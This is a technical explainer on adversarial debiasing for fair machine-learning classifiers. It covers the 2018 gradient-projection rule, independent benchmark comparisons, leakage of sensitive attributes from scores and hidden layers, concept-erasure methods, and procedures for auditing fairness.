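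In the newer run, training stopped at the third check, about half a pass through the data, when the measured gap was 0.35 percentage points. The gap on the test set was 3.3 points. The difference is more than four standard errors, and half a pass leaves little time for overfitting. All three gaps in the training log are about as small as they would be if the group labels were random. Shuffling the data may have mismatched people and their recorded sex in these checks, but the log is not enough to confirm this.

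### A working procedure

Users can't reliably tell from a class's name which algorithm it runs. For example, the listed components of *Adversarial Debiasing* in FairLib, a student package, include a gradient reversal function but no projection. A careful user would therefore read the code first and then go through the following steps.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets. Train the predictor without an adversary, and record its accuracy and its gaps between groups.
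2. Run the one-batch check of h·u. Confirm which class counts as positive and whether the adversary receives the true label.
3. Plot L_P and L_A over the whole validation set, with their baselines marked. For equalized odds, the adversary's baseline is the loss achievable from the true label alone. Plot the length of h as well.
4. At regular intervals, validate accuracy, the overall selection rate and the groups' rates for the chosen fairness definition. Choose α, the step sizes and the stopping point from these figures only. Stopping at the first good reading favors lucky ones, so measure the gap again on the test set.
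5. Freeze the final predictor and train a new adversary on its scores.
6. Repeat everything with at least ten seeds, and report the average and the spread, including runs that collapsed.

Ten seeds may still be too few. On the Adult data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a selection-rate gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points for adversarial debiasing. If 7.5 is the standard deviation between runs, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 2.4 points, and reducing it to one point would take 56 runs.

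## How does it compare with other methods in independent tests?

Results are hard to compare across papers because they vary so much between runs and because papers prepare their data differently. Han and colleagues found that published accuracies on the Adult dataset differ by up to 17 percentage points. Benchmarks reduce this problem by running many methods on the same data. Adversarial debiasing does not clearly outperform its rivals in any of the benchmarks below, but the largest one tested it without the projection term, so those results apply to gradient reversal and not to the 2018 rule.

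### The main rivals

An alternative to training an adversary is to add a penalty to the prediction loss and minimize the sum. The penalty measures how strongly the scores depend on the sensitive attribute. This approach needs no second model, which could learn too slowly or make mistakes that the predictor exploits.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a penalty of this kind. It uses a kernel, a function that rates how similar two scores are, to measure whether people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the score and the attribute are independent.

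Google's MinDiff instead penalizes the difference between two groups' score distributions. It grew out of two papers from 2019. In one, Alex Beutel and colleagues, who had used an adversary in 2017, penalized the correlation between group and score. In the other, Flavien Prost and colleagues introduced the name MinDiff and compared whole distributions with a kernel. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity of scores within each group to the similarity between groups:

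MMD² = average similarity of two women + average similarity of two men − 2 × average similarity of a woman and a man.

For an attribute with two values, HSIC and MMD are almost the same. If π is the share of women and the attribute is coded as 0 or 1, a standard form of HSIC equals π²(1 − π)² MMD². Results for HSIC are therefore some guide to MinDiff, which neither of the two large benchmarks below includes. A simpler penalty, gap regularization, compares only the groups' average scores, so it would miss the difference between the groups in the earlier example, where every woman scores 0.5 and the men score 0.2 or 0.8.

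Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed it for equalized odds in 2016. In its crudest form, it changes some decisions at random, and its effect on the 2018 paper's ordinary logistic regression can be calculated from the published counts. Suppose a program rejects a random 8.7% of the men the model selected and selects a random 6.0% of the women the model rejected. Both groups then have an expected false positive rate of 8.4% and an expected false negative rate of 42.2%, which satisfies equalized odds.

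Accuracy would be 83.6%, compared with 84.5% for the adversarially debiased model, whose error rates still differed by up to 1.1 percentage points between women and men. Thresholds on the scores should do better than random changes because they would select the rejected women with the highest scores. The published counts do not include the scores, so we cannot tell from them whether thresholds would have outperformed the adversarially debiased model.

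### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments for their Fair Fairness Benchmark, mainly on 14 tabular and image datasets. They measured fairness mostly by the gap in selection rates and the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves. The area also reflects differences that don't show up at a single threshold. In the example with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 0.3.

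For most methods, a heavier penalty made the model fairer but less accurate, so users could choose the balance they wanted. Han and colleagues tried 14 weights between 0.2 and 4 for adversarial debiasing, but the results were scattered and the weight did not control them. HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, although it did less well on images than on tabular data.

According to a footnote, the adversarial methods in the benchmark use gradient reversal "for better training stability". The benchmark cites the 2018 paper as one of five sources for its adversarial debiasing method, so a reader could easily mistake the result for a test of the projection.

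LAFTR, a 2018 adversarial method also included in the benchmark, had the most stable fairness of all the methods during training, so not all adversarial training shows this scatter. Its adversary receives a hidden representation instead of the score.

The training schedule may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues list 150 training steps for every method, with the learning rate falling tenfold every 50 steps. In that time, adversarial debiasing has to get both a predictor and its adversary to converge together, while a penalty method trains only one model. Using the same schedule for every method makes the comparison equal, but this schedule differs from the one Zhang and colleagues found necessary.

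Han and colleagues also advise against using six of the 14 datasets for fairness tests, because the gaps between groups under an ordinary model are too small or too unstable. In one of the six, an employment dataset, the selection rates of women and men differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

A newer benchmark of image models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), also uses LAFTR as its adversarial method. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, LAFTR hardly differed from ordinary training in accuracy (86.55% versus 86.57%) or in the gap between groups (6.9 percentage points versus 6.8).

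### Tests of the AIF360 version

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of code that includes the projection, reported in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They compared 17 methods on eight tasks, each pairing a dataset with a sensitive attribute. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS (the Broward County defendants), German (1,000 credit applicants), Bank (customers of a Portuguese bank) and a US survey of medical care. They applied the methods alongside seven types of ordinary model and repeated each combination 50 times with new random splits of the data.

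Chen and colleagues used AIF360's implementation of adversarial debiasing, which projects each tensor separately, but they do not discuss the projection. The table gives the average rank (1 is best) of four of the 17 methods and the share of scenarios in which each had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Average gap in error rates | True-positive-rate gap | Best trade-off |
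|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 16% |
| Reweighting | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 13% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4% |
| Fairway | 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 30% |

Reweighting gives people more or less weight in training depending on their group and true label. Fairway removes ambiguous training examples and then searches for settings that are both accurate and fair. The post-processing method changes decisions at random, as in the calculation above.

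Adversarial debiasing kept most of the accuracy but did little for fairness. Only one of the 17 methods had a worse average rank for the gap in error rates, even though AIF360's adversary receives the true label and should therefore target that gap. A low weight on the adversary's loss would produce this pattern, and Chen and colleagues do not mention raising AIF360's low default. The flaw in the adversary's form described above may also have contributed.

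Chen and colleagues judged each method's trade-off between fairness and accuracy by comparing it with a deliberately crude baseline, which replaces a random share of an ordinary model's predictions with the most common answer. The baseline also narrows the gaps between groups but lowers accuracy, so a useful method should do better, and many did not. Across all 17 methods, a quarter of the runs made both accuracy and fairness worse.

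The results for adversarial debiasing depended heavily on the task. It had the best trade-off in 63% of scenarios for race in COMPAS, but in none for sex in the same dataset. It also never had the best trade-off on the two German tasks or the Bank task, which come from two of the datasets that Han and colleagues advise against. Without those three tasks, its share rises from 16% to 26%, the same as Fairway's. This shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of data, though dropping tasks after seeing the results is not a fair way to choose a winner.

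AIF360's adversarial debiasing normally trains its own neural network, whichever ordinary model it is compared with. Some of the differences in accuracy may therefore come from comparing a neural network with, for example, a random forest, rather than from the adversary.

More recent papers still use the method as a baseline. In *FML-bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that do machine-learning research, the systems start from AIF360's adversarial debiasing on COMPAS and try to reduce the gap in error rates without losing accuracy. The projected version is therefore the starting point for improvement rather than one of several methods being compared.

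*FairRF* (2026) lists adversarial debiasing among the leading methods for fairness with one or several sensitive attributes. It describes an adversary that works from "internal representations", whereas the 2018 adversary receives only the predictor's output. This description does not show which update rule the *FairRF* experiments used.

### Adjusting a finished model

Researchers can also use an adversary to correct a model after training. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, first train an ordinary model f, then a second model, the adjuster, which adds a correction to each of f's outputs. They train the adjuster to keep the corrected predictions close to f's originals while raising the adversary's loss. The adjuster never uses the true labels, so a company could adjust a model it had bought without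 seeing its training data.

For linear regression, they prove that this gives the same result as debiasing during training, provided the fairness penalty is convex and does not depend on the labels. The reason is a property of least squares. If f is the best linear fit to the labels Y, the squared error of any other linear model h on the same features is

‖h − Y‖² = ‖f − Y‖² + ‖h − f‖².

The first term on the right does not depend on h. Keeping h close to f is therefore equivalent to keeping it close to the labels, so adding the same fairness penalty to both problems gives the same solution. For classification, Eberhard and colleagues prove only a bound on the difference in loss, which was close to zero in their experiments.

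They tested both approaches on three datasets, German, Adult and COMPAS, with age, sex and race as the respective sensitive attributes. Each method was run 250 times per dataset, using 50 random seeds and five splits of the data per seed. The predictor was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the adversary was a logistic regression. They set the fairness weights to bring the ratio of the groups' selection rates close to 1, which is demographic parity, although they call it equalized odds.

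| | German | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: ordinary model | 70.55% | 80.36% | 66.29% |
| Accuracy: adversarial debiasing | 69.80% | 78.02% | 65.88% |
| Accuracy: adjuster | 69.77% | 77.95% | 65.84% |
| Ratio of favorable rates: ordinary model | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Ratio of favorable rates: adversarial debiasing | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Ratio of favorable rates: adjuster | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

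The two methods are nearly equal on all three datasets, but only COMPAS is a convincing test. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give 70% accuracy and a ratio of exactly 1. Both debiased models may have done little more than approve everyone. On Adult, the ordinary model's ratio of 0.00 means that it classified practically no women as high earners. Its accuracy is also well below the 86.0% of the 2018 paper's logistic regression, so it was a poor starting point.

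Eberhard and colleagues did not test the projection either. Their update is gradient reversal, and their theory assumes a fixed weight on the fairness penalty. The projection changes the effective weight at every step, so the proof that the two approaches agree does not automatically extend to the 2018 update rule.

### The case for separate thresholds

A more radical objection is that fairness training may be unnecessary if the aim is equal error rates. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* for training the most accurate model available and then setting a threshold for each group. Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed this kind of post-processing.

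Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes had made post-processing look worse than it is. The first was comparing methods at different levels of fairness. Post-processing usually enforced exactly equal error rates, while other methods were allowed small gaps and could therefore be more accurate. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that finds the most accurate decisions for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five percentage points removes the need for random decisions.

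The second mistake was to compare methods built on different models. A fairness method based on a strong neural network may beat a post-processed logistic regression because the network predicts better. To correct this, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They take the scores of a model trained for fairness and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness, which shows how accurate the underlying scores are. After removing the fairness constraints from all models in this way, they can pick the most accurate one and set new thresholds for any desired level of fairness.

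They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, each covering 49,000 to 2.3 million people. Five datasets came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and one came from a medical survey. In each of 11 test scenarios, they tried 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each combination. In the main tests, they compared four racial groups and measured the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

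In every scenario, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Hardt's earlier theory predicts this when the model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's probability of the outcome. Modern tree-based methods probably produce such scores on tabular data.

Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial debiasing, so their result applies to it only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly strong for tabular data. An adversarially trained model could beat the thresholds only if its scores contained useful information that the best ordinary model's scores lacked. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression on the Adult dataset, and in Cruz and Hardt's main tests no model based on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

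On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such gains may come from the extra computation some of these methods use; one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

Their evidence also does not cover images or text. Savani, White and Govindarajulu, in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020), studied large networks that a user fine-tunes for a new task. On three tabular datasets and the CelebA image dataset, they found that changing the network's weights was much more effective than three kinds of post-processing. One of their methods multiplied every weight by random noise many times and kept the best result. But they did not test the more flexible version of post-processing that Cruz and Hardt later developed.

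The main drawback of separate thresholds is that the user must know each person's group when making the decision. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, give this as one reason to look for alternatives. But in the 2018 Adult experiment, the predictor already received sex as an input, so separate thresholds would have required no extra information. Adversarial debiasing has an advantage here only if its predictor doesn't need the group as an input, and such a predictor may be less accurate or less fair than the published one.

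### Does any study isolate the projection?

The four main studies tell readers little about the projection itself.

| Study | Data | Fairness measure | Runs | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 14 datasets of tables and images, plus text | Mainly selection rates and score distributions | 45,079 in total | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Eight tasks from five tabular datasets | Selection rates and error rates | 50 per combination | Yes, through AIF360 |
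| Eberhard and colleagues | German, Adult and COMPAS | Ratio of selection rates | 250 per method and dataset | No |
| Cruz and Hardt | Six tabular datasets | Equalized odds | 11,000 models | Adversarial debiasing not tested |

The studies in the first two rows differ in their networks, adversaries, weights and data as well as in the projection, so comparing them would not isolate the projection's effect. Isolating it requires running the same method with and without the projection term, as two smaller studies did.

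Celis and Keswani compared training with the projection to ordinary gradient descent without it, using Adult and simulated data in which they varied the correlation between the label and the sensitive attribute. They measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates, where a higher ratio is fairer. The models became much fairer with the projection. Without it, the ratio was high at first but soon fell, and the model was never accurate and fair at the same time. After 50 steps, it was not fair at any level of correlation.

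This is the most direct evidence for the projection, but the weight schedule may explain the result. Celis and Keswani's algorithm uses α = 1/√t, so the push against the adversary weakens during training, with α down to 0.14 at step 50. In the invented game above, gradient reversal with that weight would settle at w₁ = 0.88, close to the undebiased value of 1, while the projected update would still tend towards zero. If both updates used this schedule, the experiment shows that the projection works with a small, shrinking weight, but not that it beats gradient reversal with a larger weight.

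The second study, *A Tale of Fairness Revisited* (2021), found that its neural network's accuracy rose from 83.9% with the normal update to 88.1% when the update included the projection, reportedly without a loss of fairness. However, its evidence of fairness for the normal update is an adversary with an AUC of 0.44. AUC is the probability that the adversary ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Reversing this adversary's ranking would give 0.56, so the scores still contained some information about the sensitive attribute.

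Neither comparison shows whether the projection gives a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness or only a stronger push against the adversary. Because the projection amounts to gradient reversal with an adaptive weight, running both updates at the same α does not compare them fairly. A better experiment would use the same networks, data and seeds for both, try a wide range of weights for each, and compare the highest accuracy at each level of fairness. Including one-sided projection would also show how much accuracy the 2018 rule loses by projecting when the gradients do not conflict.

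## Does the sensitive information really disappear?

The benchmarks above measure gaps between groups in a model's outputs. A model can close those gaps and still contain enough information for someone to infer a person's sex or race. The sensitive attribute can be independent of the model's decisions, of its scores, or of its inner representation, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes in a hidden layer before it produces the score.

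If a hidden layer contains no information about the sensitive attribute, the scores computed from it are independent of that attribute, and so are decisions made by applying any single threshold to those scores. Neither implication holds in reverse. The 2018 method is meant to produce independent scores, so it can succeed even if a hidden layer still reveals the attribute, and equal selection rates are not enough to show that it has succeeded. For equalized odds, the same distinctions apply among people with the same true label.

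### How decisions, scores and layers come apart

Suppose half of the women score 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of the men score 0.1 and half 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, so the decisions are independent of sex. But each score occurs in only one group, so anyone who sees a person's score can tell their sex. A threshold of 0.7 would select half of the men and no women.

In the simulated example of Zhang and colleagues, the debiased predictor was σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), whose score is independent of the sensitive attribute r. A network could still compute this score from a hidden layer with one unit for u and another for r, and anyone with access to that layer could read off r. A layer that held only u − r would not reveal r, but the 2018 method does not favor such a layer in training, because the adversary does not receive the layer as input.

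What the layer contains may not matter if a lender uses only the score, but it does matter if the lender passes the representation to another company, which then trains its own classifier on it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), the source of the LAFTR method in the benchmarks above, attaches the adversary to the representation for this reason. The decisions of any classifier built on the representation could also serve as guesses about the sensitive attribute, and the best possible adversary does at least as well as those guesses. Its success therefore sets an upper limit on the selection-rate gap of every such classifier. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) presents this as an advantage over the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which receives only predictions and labels.

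If the two groups are equally large and an attacker guesses group membership with accuracy a, using those guesses as decisions would give selection rates that differ by 2a − 1. An accuracy of 56%, only 6 percentage points above chance, corresponds to a gap of 12 percentage points.

### Fresh attackers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave the first clear warning that an adversary can fail during training even though the representation still contains the sensitive information. A recurrent neural network encoded each tweet as a representation, which a classifier used to predict either the tweet's sentiment, labelled using emoji deleted from the text, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer used the same representation to guess the author's race, gender or age. Training used gradient reversal,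 without the projection term.

They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. The adversaries had ended training with 50% to 54% accuracy, and the attackers did better in every case.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
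|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the leakage about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the leakage about gender. The attacker probably does better than the adversary because its target is fixed. During training, the encoder changes in response to whatever the adversary learns to use, so an adversary at 50% accuracy may simply not have adapted to the latest change.

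Elazar and Goldberg found that sensitive information remained even in the encodings of the training tweets, where attackers reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so a failure to generalize does not explain the leakage. For sentiment and race, an attacker reached 59.7% on tweets not used in adversarial training, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets.

They then tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger adversaries helped with gender and sometimes with age, but not with race in the sentiment task. Giving the adversary a higher weight had mixed results, and at a weight of 5 the sentiment classifier learned nothing. Using five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% in the sentiment and race case, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers and delaying its effect on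 the encoder did not improve the results further.

Sometimes the sensitive information remains in the representation but is scaled so badly that a classifier fails to find it. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a new classifier with the same design as the adversary could not predict the sensitive attribute from an adversarially trained representation. After standard scaling, which gives every feature the same mean and spread, a classifier with that design could predict it. Scaling adds no information, so the representation must already have contained the attribute.

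### How far the Twitter result generalizes

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. The tweets in those experiments came from only 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each, and the original random split could put the same person's tweets in both the training and test data. An attacker could therefore gain accuracy by recognizing individual people instead of learning what is typical of their gender or age.

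Barrett and colleagues created a test set that shared no authors with the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%. On tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts from other sources, their accuracy was between 48% and 53%, apart from 55.1% for age on blogs. Attackers on the model without adversarial training were also close to chance on these other sources. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

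This weakens the gender and age results considerably, but it leaves open whether an attacker trained on blogs could find gender in the representations of blogs. The re-examination also did not cover race, where leakage was highest. The race labels have a different weakness, because an automatic method assigned them partly from the words in the tweets, so the text was bound to predict them unusually well. The experiments show that an adversary's accuracy is an unreliable measure of leakage, but the amount of leakage may differ in other data.

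### A theorem about favorable conditions

One might expect removal to work if the sensitive information were easy to find. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it can still fail. They assume that:

- a frozen representation already keeps task features and sensitive features in separate entries;
- the task features alone are enough to predict the label perfectly, and the sensitive features alone are enough to predict the attribute perfectly, in both cases with a linear classifier;
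- training adds one linear layer, followed by a linear predictor and a linear adversary;
- the predictor maximizes its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest person;
- among the people nearest to that boundary, the sensitive features agree with the true label.

An encoding that ignores the sensitive features would then be perfectly accurate. But the theorem shows that there is another encoding that uses these features, gives the predictor a larger margin and leaves the adversary's accuracy unchanged. Under a further condition on the people near the boundary, this second encoding also does better on the combined objective of predictor and adversary.

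In an invented example, there are four equally common types of people, each described by a task feature m and a sex feature s, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. A positive encoding means "high income".

| | m | s | Clean encoding: m | Mixed encoding: 0.8m + 0.6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| High-earning women | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Low-earning men | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |
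| Low-earning women | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

Both encodings classify everyone correctly. The theorem's adversary has no constant term, so only the sign of the encoding affects its guess, and it is right half the time in both cases. But the mixed encoding increases the margin from 1 to 1.4, so a predictor that maximizes its margin will use it. Sex and income are uncorrelated in this population as a whole, but they only need to agree for the people closest to the boundary, the high-earning men and low-earning women.

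The theorem proves that a preferable unclean encoding exists, but not that training will find it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested RoBERTa, a language model, without the theorem's assumptions. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Adversarial removal reduced its reliance on these words, but a substantial amount remained. In two Twitter tasks, removal did not significantly reduce reliance on the sensitive attributes, gender and race. Adversarial training even made a classifier that did not rely on negation words start relying on them.

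### What carries over to a single score

Elazar and Goldberg studied gradient reversal on representations, as did Kumar and colleagues, so neither result tests the 2018 method. Part of the theorem's lesson still applies, because the encodings in the example are single numbers that could also be scores, and an adversary that uses only the decision cannot distinguish them. The adversary in the 2018 Adult experiment comes close to using only the decision when it sharpens the score heavily.

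A more flexible adversary could overcome this limitation by learning that a score of 1.4 always belongs to a man and 1.8 to a woman. But it could also identify everyone's sex from the clean encoding, where 1 always belongs to a man and 3 to a woman. Kumar and colleagues call an encoding "clean" if it would stay the same when only the person's sensitive attribute changed. This is different from statistical independence, so their theorem does not contradict the fairness proofs of Zhang and colleagues, which assume the best possible adversary.

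Such an adversary is much easier to approximate for a score than for a representation with hundreds of entries. An auditor could sort 8,000 people by score into 20 bins of 400 and calculate the share of women in each. With about one third women overall, each share would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. This simple adversary can detect differences in average, spread or shape, provided they are wider than a bin. The same approach would fail on a layer with 300 units, because splitting each unit's range in two would give 2³⁰⁰ bins.

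Kumar and colleagues also point out that a classifier need not use everything in its representation. Being able to recover the sensitive attribute from a layer therefore does not prove that the decisions depend on it. If the goal is fair decisions, they suggest placing requirements on the predictions rather than the representation, as the 2018 method does.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured leakage at both levels. They predicted the sentiment of tweets using a frozen text encoder followed by two trainable layers, and attached adversaries to the last hidden layer through gradient reversal. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, while the test data was balanced. The attackers were linear, so the leakage figures are probably too low, if anything.

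| | Task accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Attacker on hidden layer | Attacker on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several adversaries, trained to differ | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The adversaries acted on the hidden layer, yet leakage there barely changed. Leakage from the output fell much further, though not to 50%. Han, Baldwin and Cohn partly attribute the remaining leakage to the frozen encoder. They also found that the adversaries in an ordinary ensemble tend to become nearly identical. To prevent this, they added a penalty that pushes the adversaries' own hidden representations towards right angles with one another. This made the decisions fairer and training more stable, but the hidden layer still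 leaked sensitive information.

These adversaries did not receive the true label. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022), the same researchers included it, as Zhang and colleagues do for equalized odds. Among models allowed to lose up to 5% of their accuracy on the tweet data, adding the label reduced the gap in true positive rates from 7.1 to 4.8 points and raised accuracy from 68.1% to 70.3%. Results without the label varied widely between runs, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

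*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) attaches adversaries to every layer of a text encoder and needs no labels for the sensitive attribute. The adversaries instead detect examples on which the model seems to rely on shortcuts. With BERT, a widely used language model, the method reduced the true-positive-rate gap in sentiment analysis by 10.6%. But the fairness measures are all computed from the model's outputs, so they do not show whether the sensitive information was removed from the layers.

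The most favorable evidence comes from *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022), which reports attacks on the scores of models trained with and without adversarial debiasing. Debiasing reduced the attacker's accuracy to close to 50% on every dataset, however high it had been, but also reduced the models' own accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection term, but it supports the view that removing information from a score is more realistic than removing it from a layer.

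### Projecting representations instead of gradients

Another family of methods removes information from the representation after training. It also uses the word "projection", which invites confusion with the 2018 update rule. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier with weights θ to predict the sensitive attribute, then replaces every person's representation x with

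x − (θ·x / |θ|²) θ.

This projection removes the component of x along θ, so the classifier makes the same prediction for everyone. INLP then trains another classifier on the new representations and repeats the process until linear classifiers no longer predict the sensitive attribute well.

The formula has the same form as the projection term in the 2018 rule, but it is applied to x and θ instead of g and h.

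| | Gradient projection (2018) | Representation projection |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The predictor's next weight update | Each person's representation |
| Direction | Gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the predictor's weights | A classifier's weights, or its gradient with respect to the representation |
| Timing | At every training step | After the encoder's training |
| Immediate effect | To first order, the prediction gradient no longer helps the adversary | That classifier can no longer tell the groups apart |

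LEACE, a 2023 method, replaces INLP's repeated steps with a single projection. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe it as a least-squares solution that removes the attribute with an oblique projection. Its proof covers only linear attackers, which can miss differences in spread or shape.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend INLP to nonlinear classifiers with iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). If f(x) is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, so that zero means "undecided", IGBP replaces x with

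x − f(x) ∇ₓf / |∇ₓf|².

Each IGBP step moves a representation onto the decision boundary of a linear approximation of the classifier f. If f is linear, ∇ₓf is θ and the step is the same as in INLP. IGBP takes the gradient with respect to the representation x rather than the weights W, so it still projects representations.

Iskander and colleagues tested these methods on word embeddings from which a word's gender association could initially be predicted with 100% accuracy. After INLP, a linear attacker reached only 55.0%, but a nonlinear one still reached 94.4%. After IGBP, the linear attacker reached 56.6% and the nonlinear one 69.9%. With only the linear attacker, INLP would have looked slightly better than IGBP.

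Projection can also remove too much. Kumar and colleagues prove that if task and sensitive features are correlated, INLP's attribute classifier will use both. Even the first projection then damages the task features, and enough projections can erase everything. They also applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the sensitive attribute and so should have been left unchanged. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced them to random guessing whenever the label and attribute were correlated. On synthetic text, stopping INLP early could produce a classifier that relied on the attribute more than the original had.

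*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes protection against nonlinear attackers as largely an open problem. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods on three text datasets, using the most accurate of several nonlinear attackers. When BERT was fine-tuned for each task, even the best earlier method left the attacker's accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder with a penalty on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence described above, and brought attackers' accuracy close to that rate.

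This protection can greatly reduce accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods on short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession without revealing gender. When attackers could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, which is near chance, Obliviator's BERT representations allowed 56% to 61% accuracy on 28 professions, while the paper's new method allowed about 74%. The new method trains an encoder to remove gender, and a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output and the person's gender. Since the decoder is given gender separately, training penalizes the encoder only for losing other information.

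Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction together with exact independence would remove the attribute and nothing else. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but profession is rarely independent of gender. It also does not show that training achieves both conditions. They warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

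### Auditing a finished model

The auditor first freezes the model and decides whether to test its decisions, its scores or a hidden layer. The attackers need data that was not used in debiasing, split into training, validation and test sets, with each person in only one set. If the model will be used on a different population, the audit should also include data from that population.

The binned attacker above and a small set of decision trees are usually enough to test a score. To test a layer, an auditor should standardize the features and try at least a linear model, a kernel method, a neural network and boosted trees. The auditor then picks the best attacker on the validation set and runs only that one on the test set, because reporting the highest of several test results would exaggerate the leakage.

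Judging an attacker's accuracy requires the right baseline. In the Adult test set, 66.7% of people are men, so an attacker that always answers "man" is right 66.7% of the time. When one group is this much larger, accuracy can hide large differences in selection rates. Zhang and colleagues' model without debiasing selects 25.4% of men and 8.2% of women, but men are the majority of both those selected and those rejected. An attacker that sees only the decisions therefore cannot beat 66.7%, so judged by accuracy, the model seems to leak nothing.

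Balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy on women and on men, avoids this problem because its baseline is always 50%. An attacker that guesses "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected has a balanced accuracy of 58.6%, and doubling the 8.6 points above the baseline gives the selection gap of about 17 points. *Dikaios* (2022), a tool for auditing privacy, adjusts the attacker's threshold for unequal groups. In its evaluation, the privacy risk of fairness methods varied greatly with the groups' proportions, so an audit should use the proportions expected in practice.

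A test for equalized odds should count only what the attacker learns beyond what the true label already reveals. The simplest way to do this is to run the attack separately on high earners and low earners. Using the debiased Adult model's decisions, the attacker's balanced accuracy is 50.5% among high earners and 50.3% among low earners, down from 54.1% and 53.3% before debiasing. The published counts are not enough to tell whether the model's scores would pass the same test.

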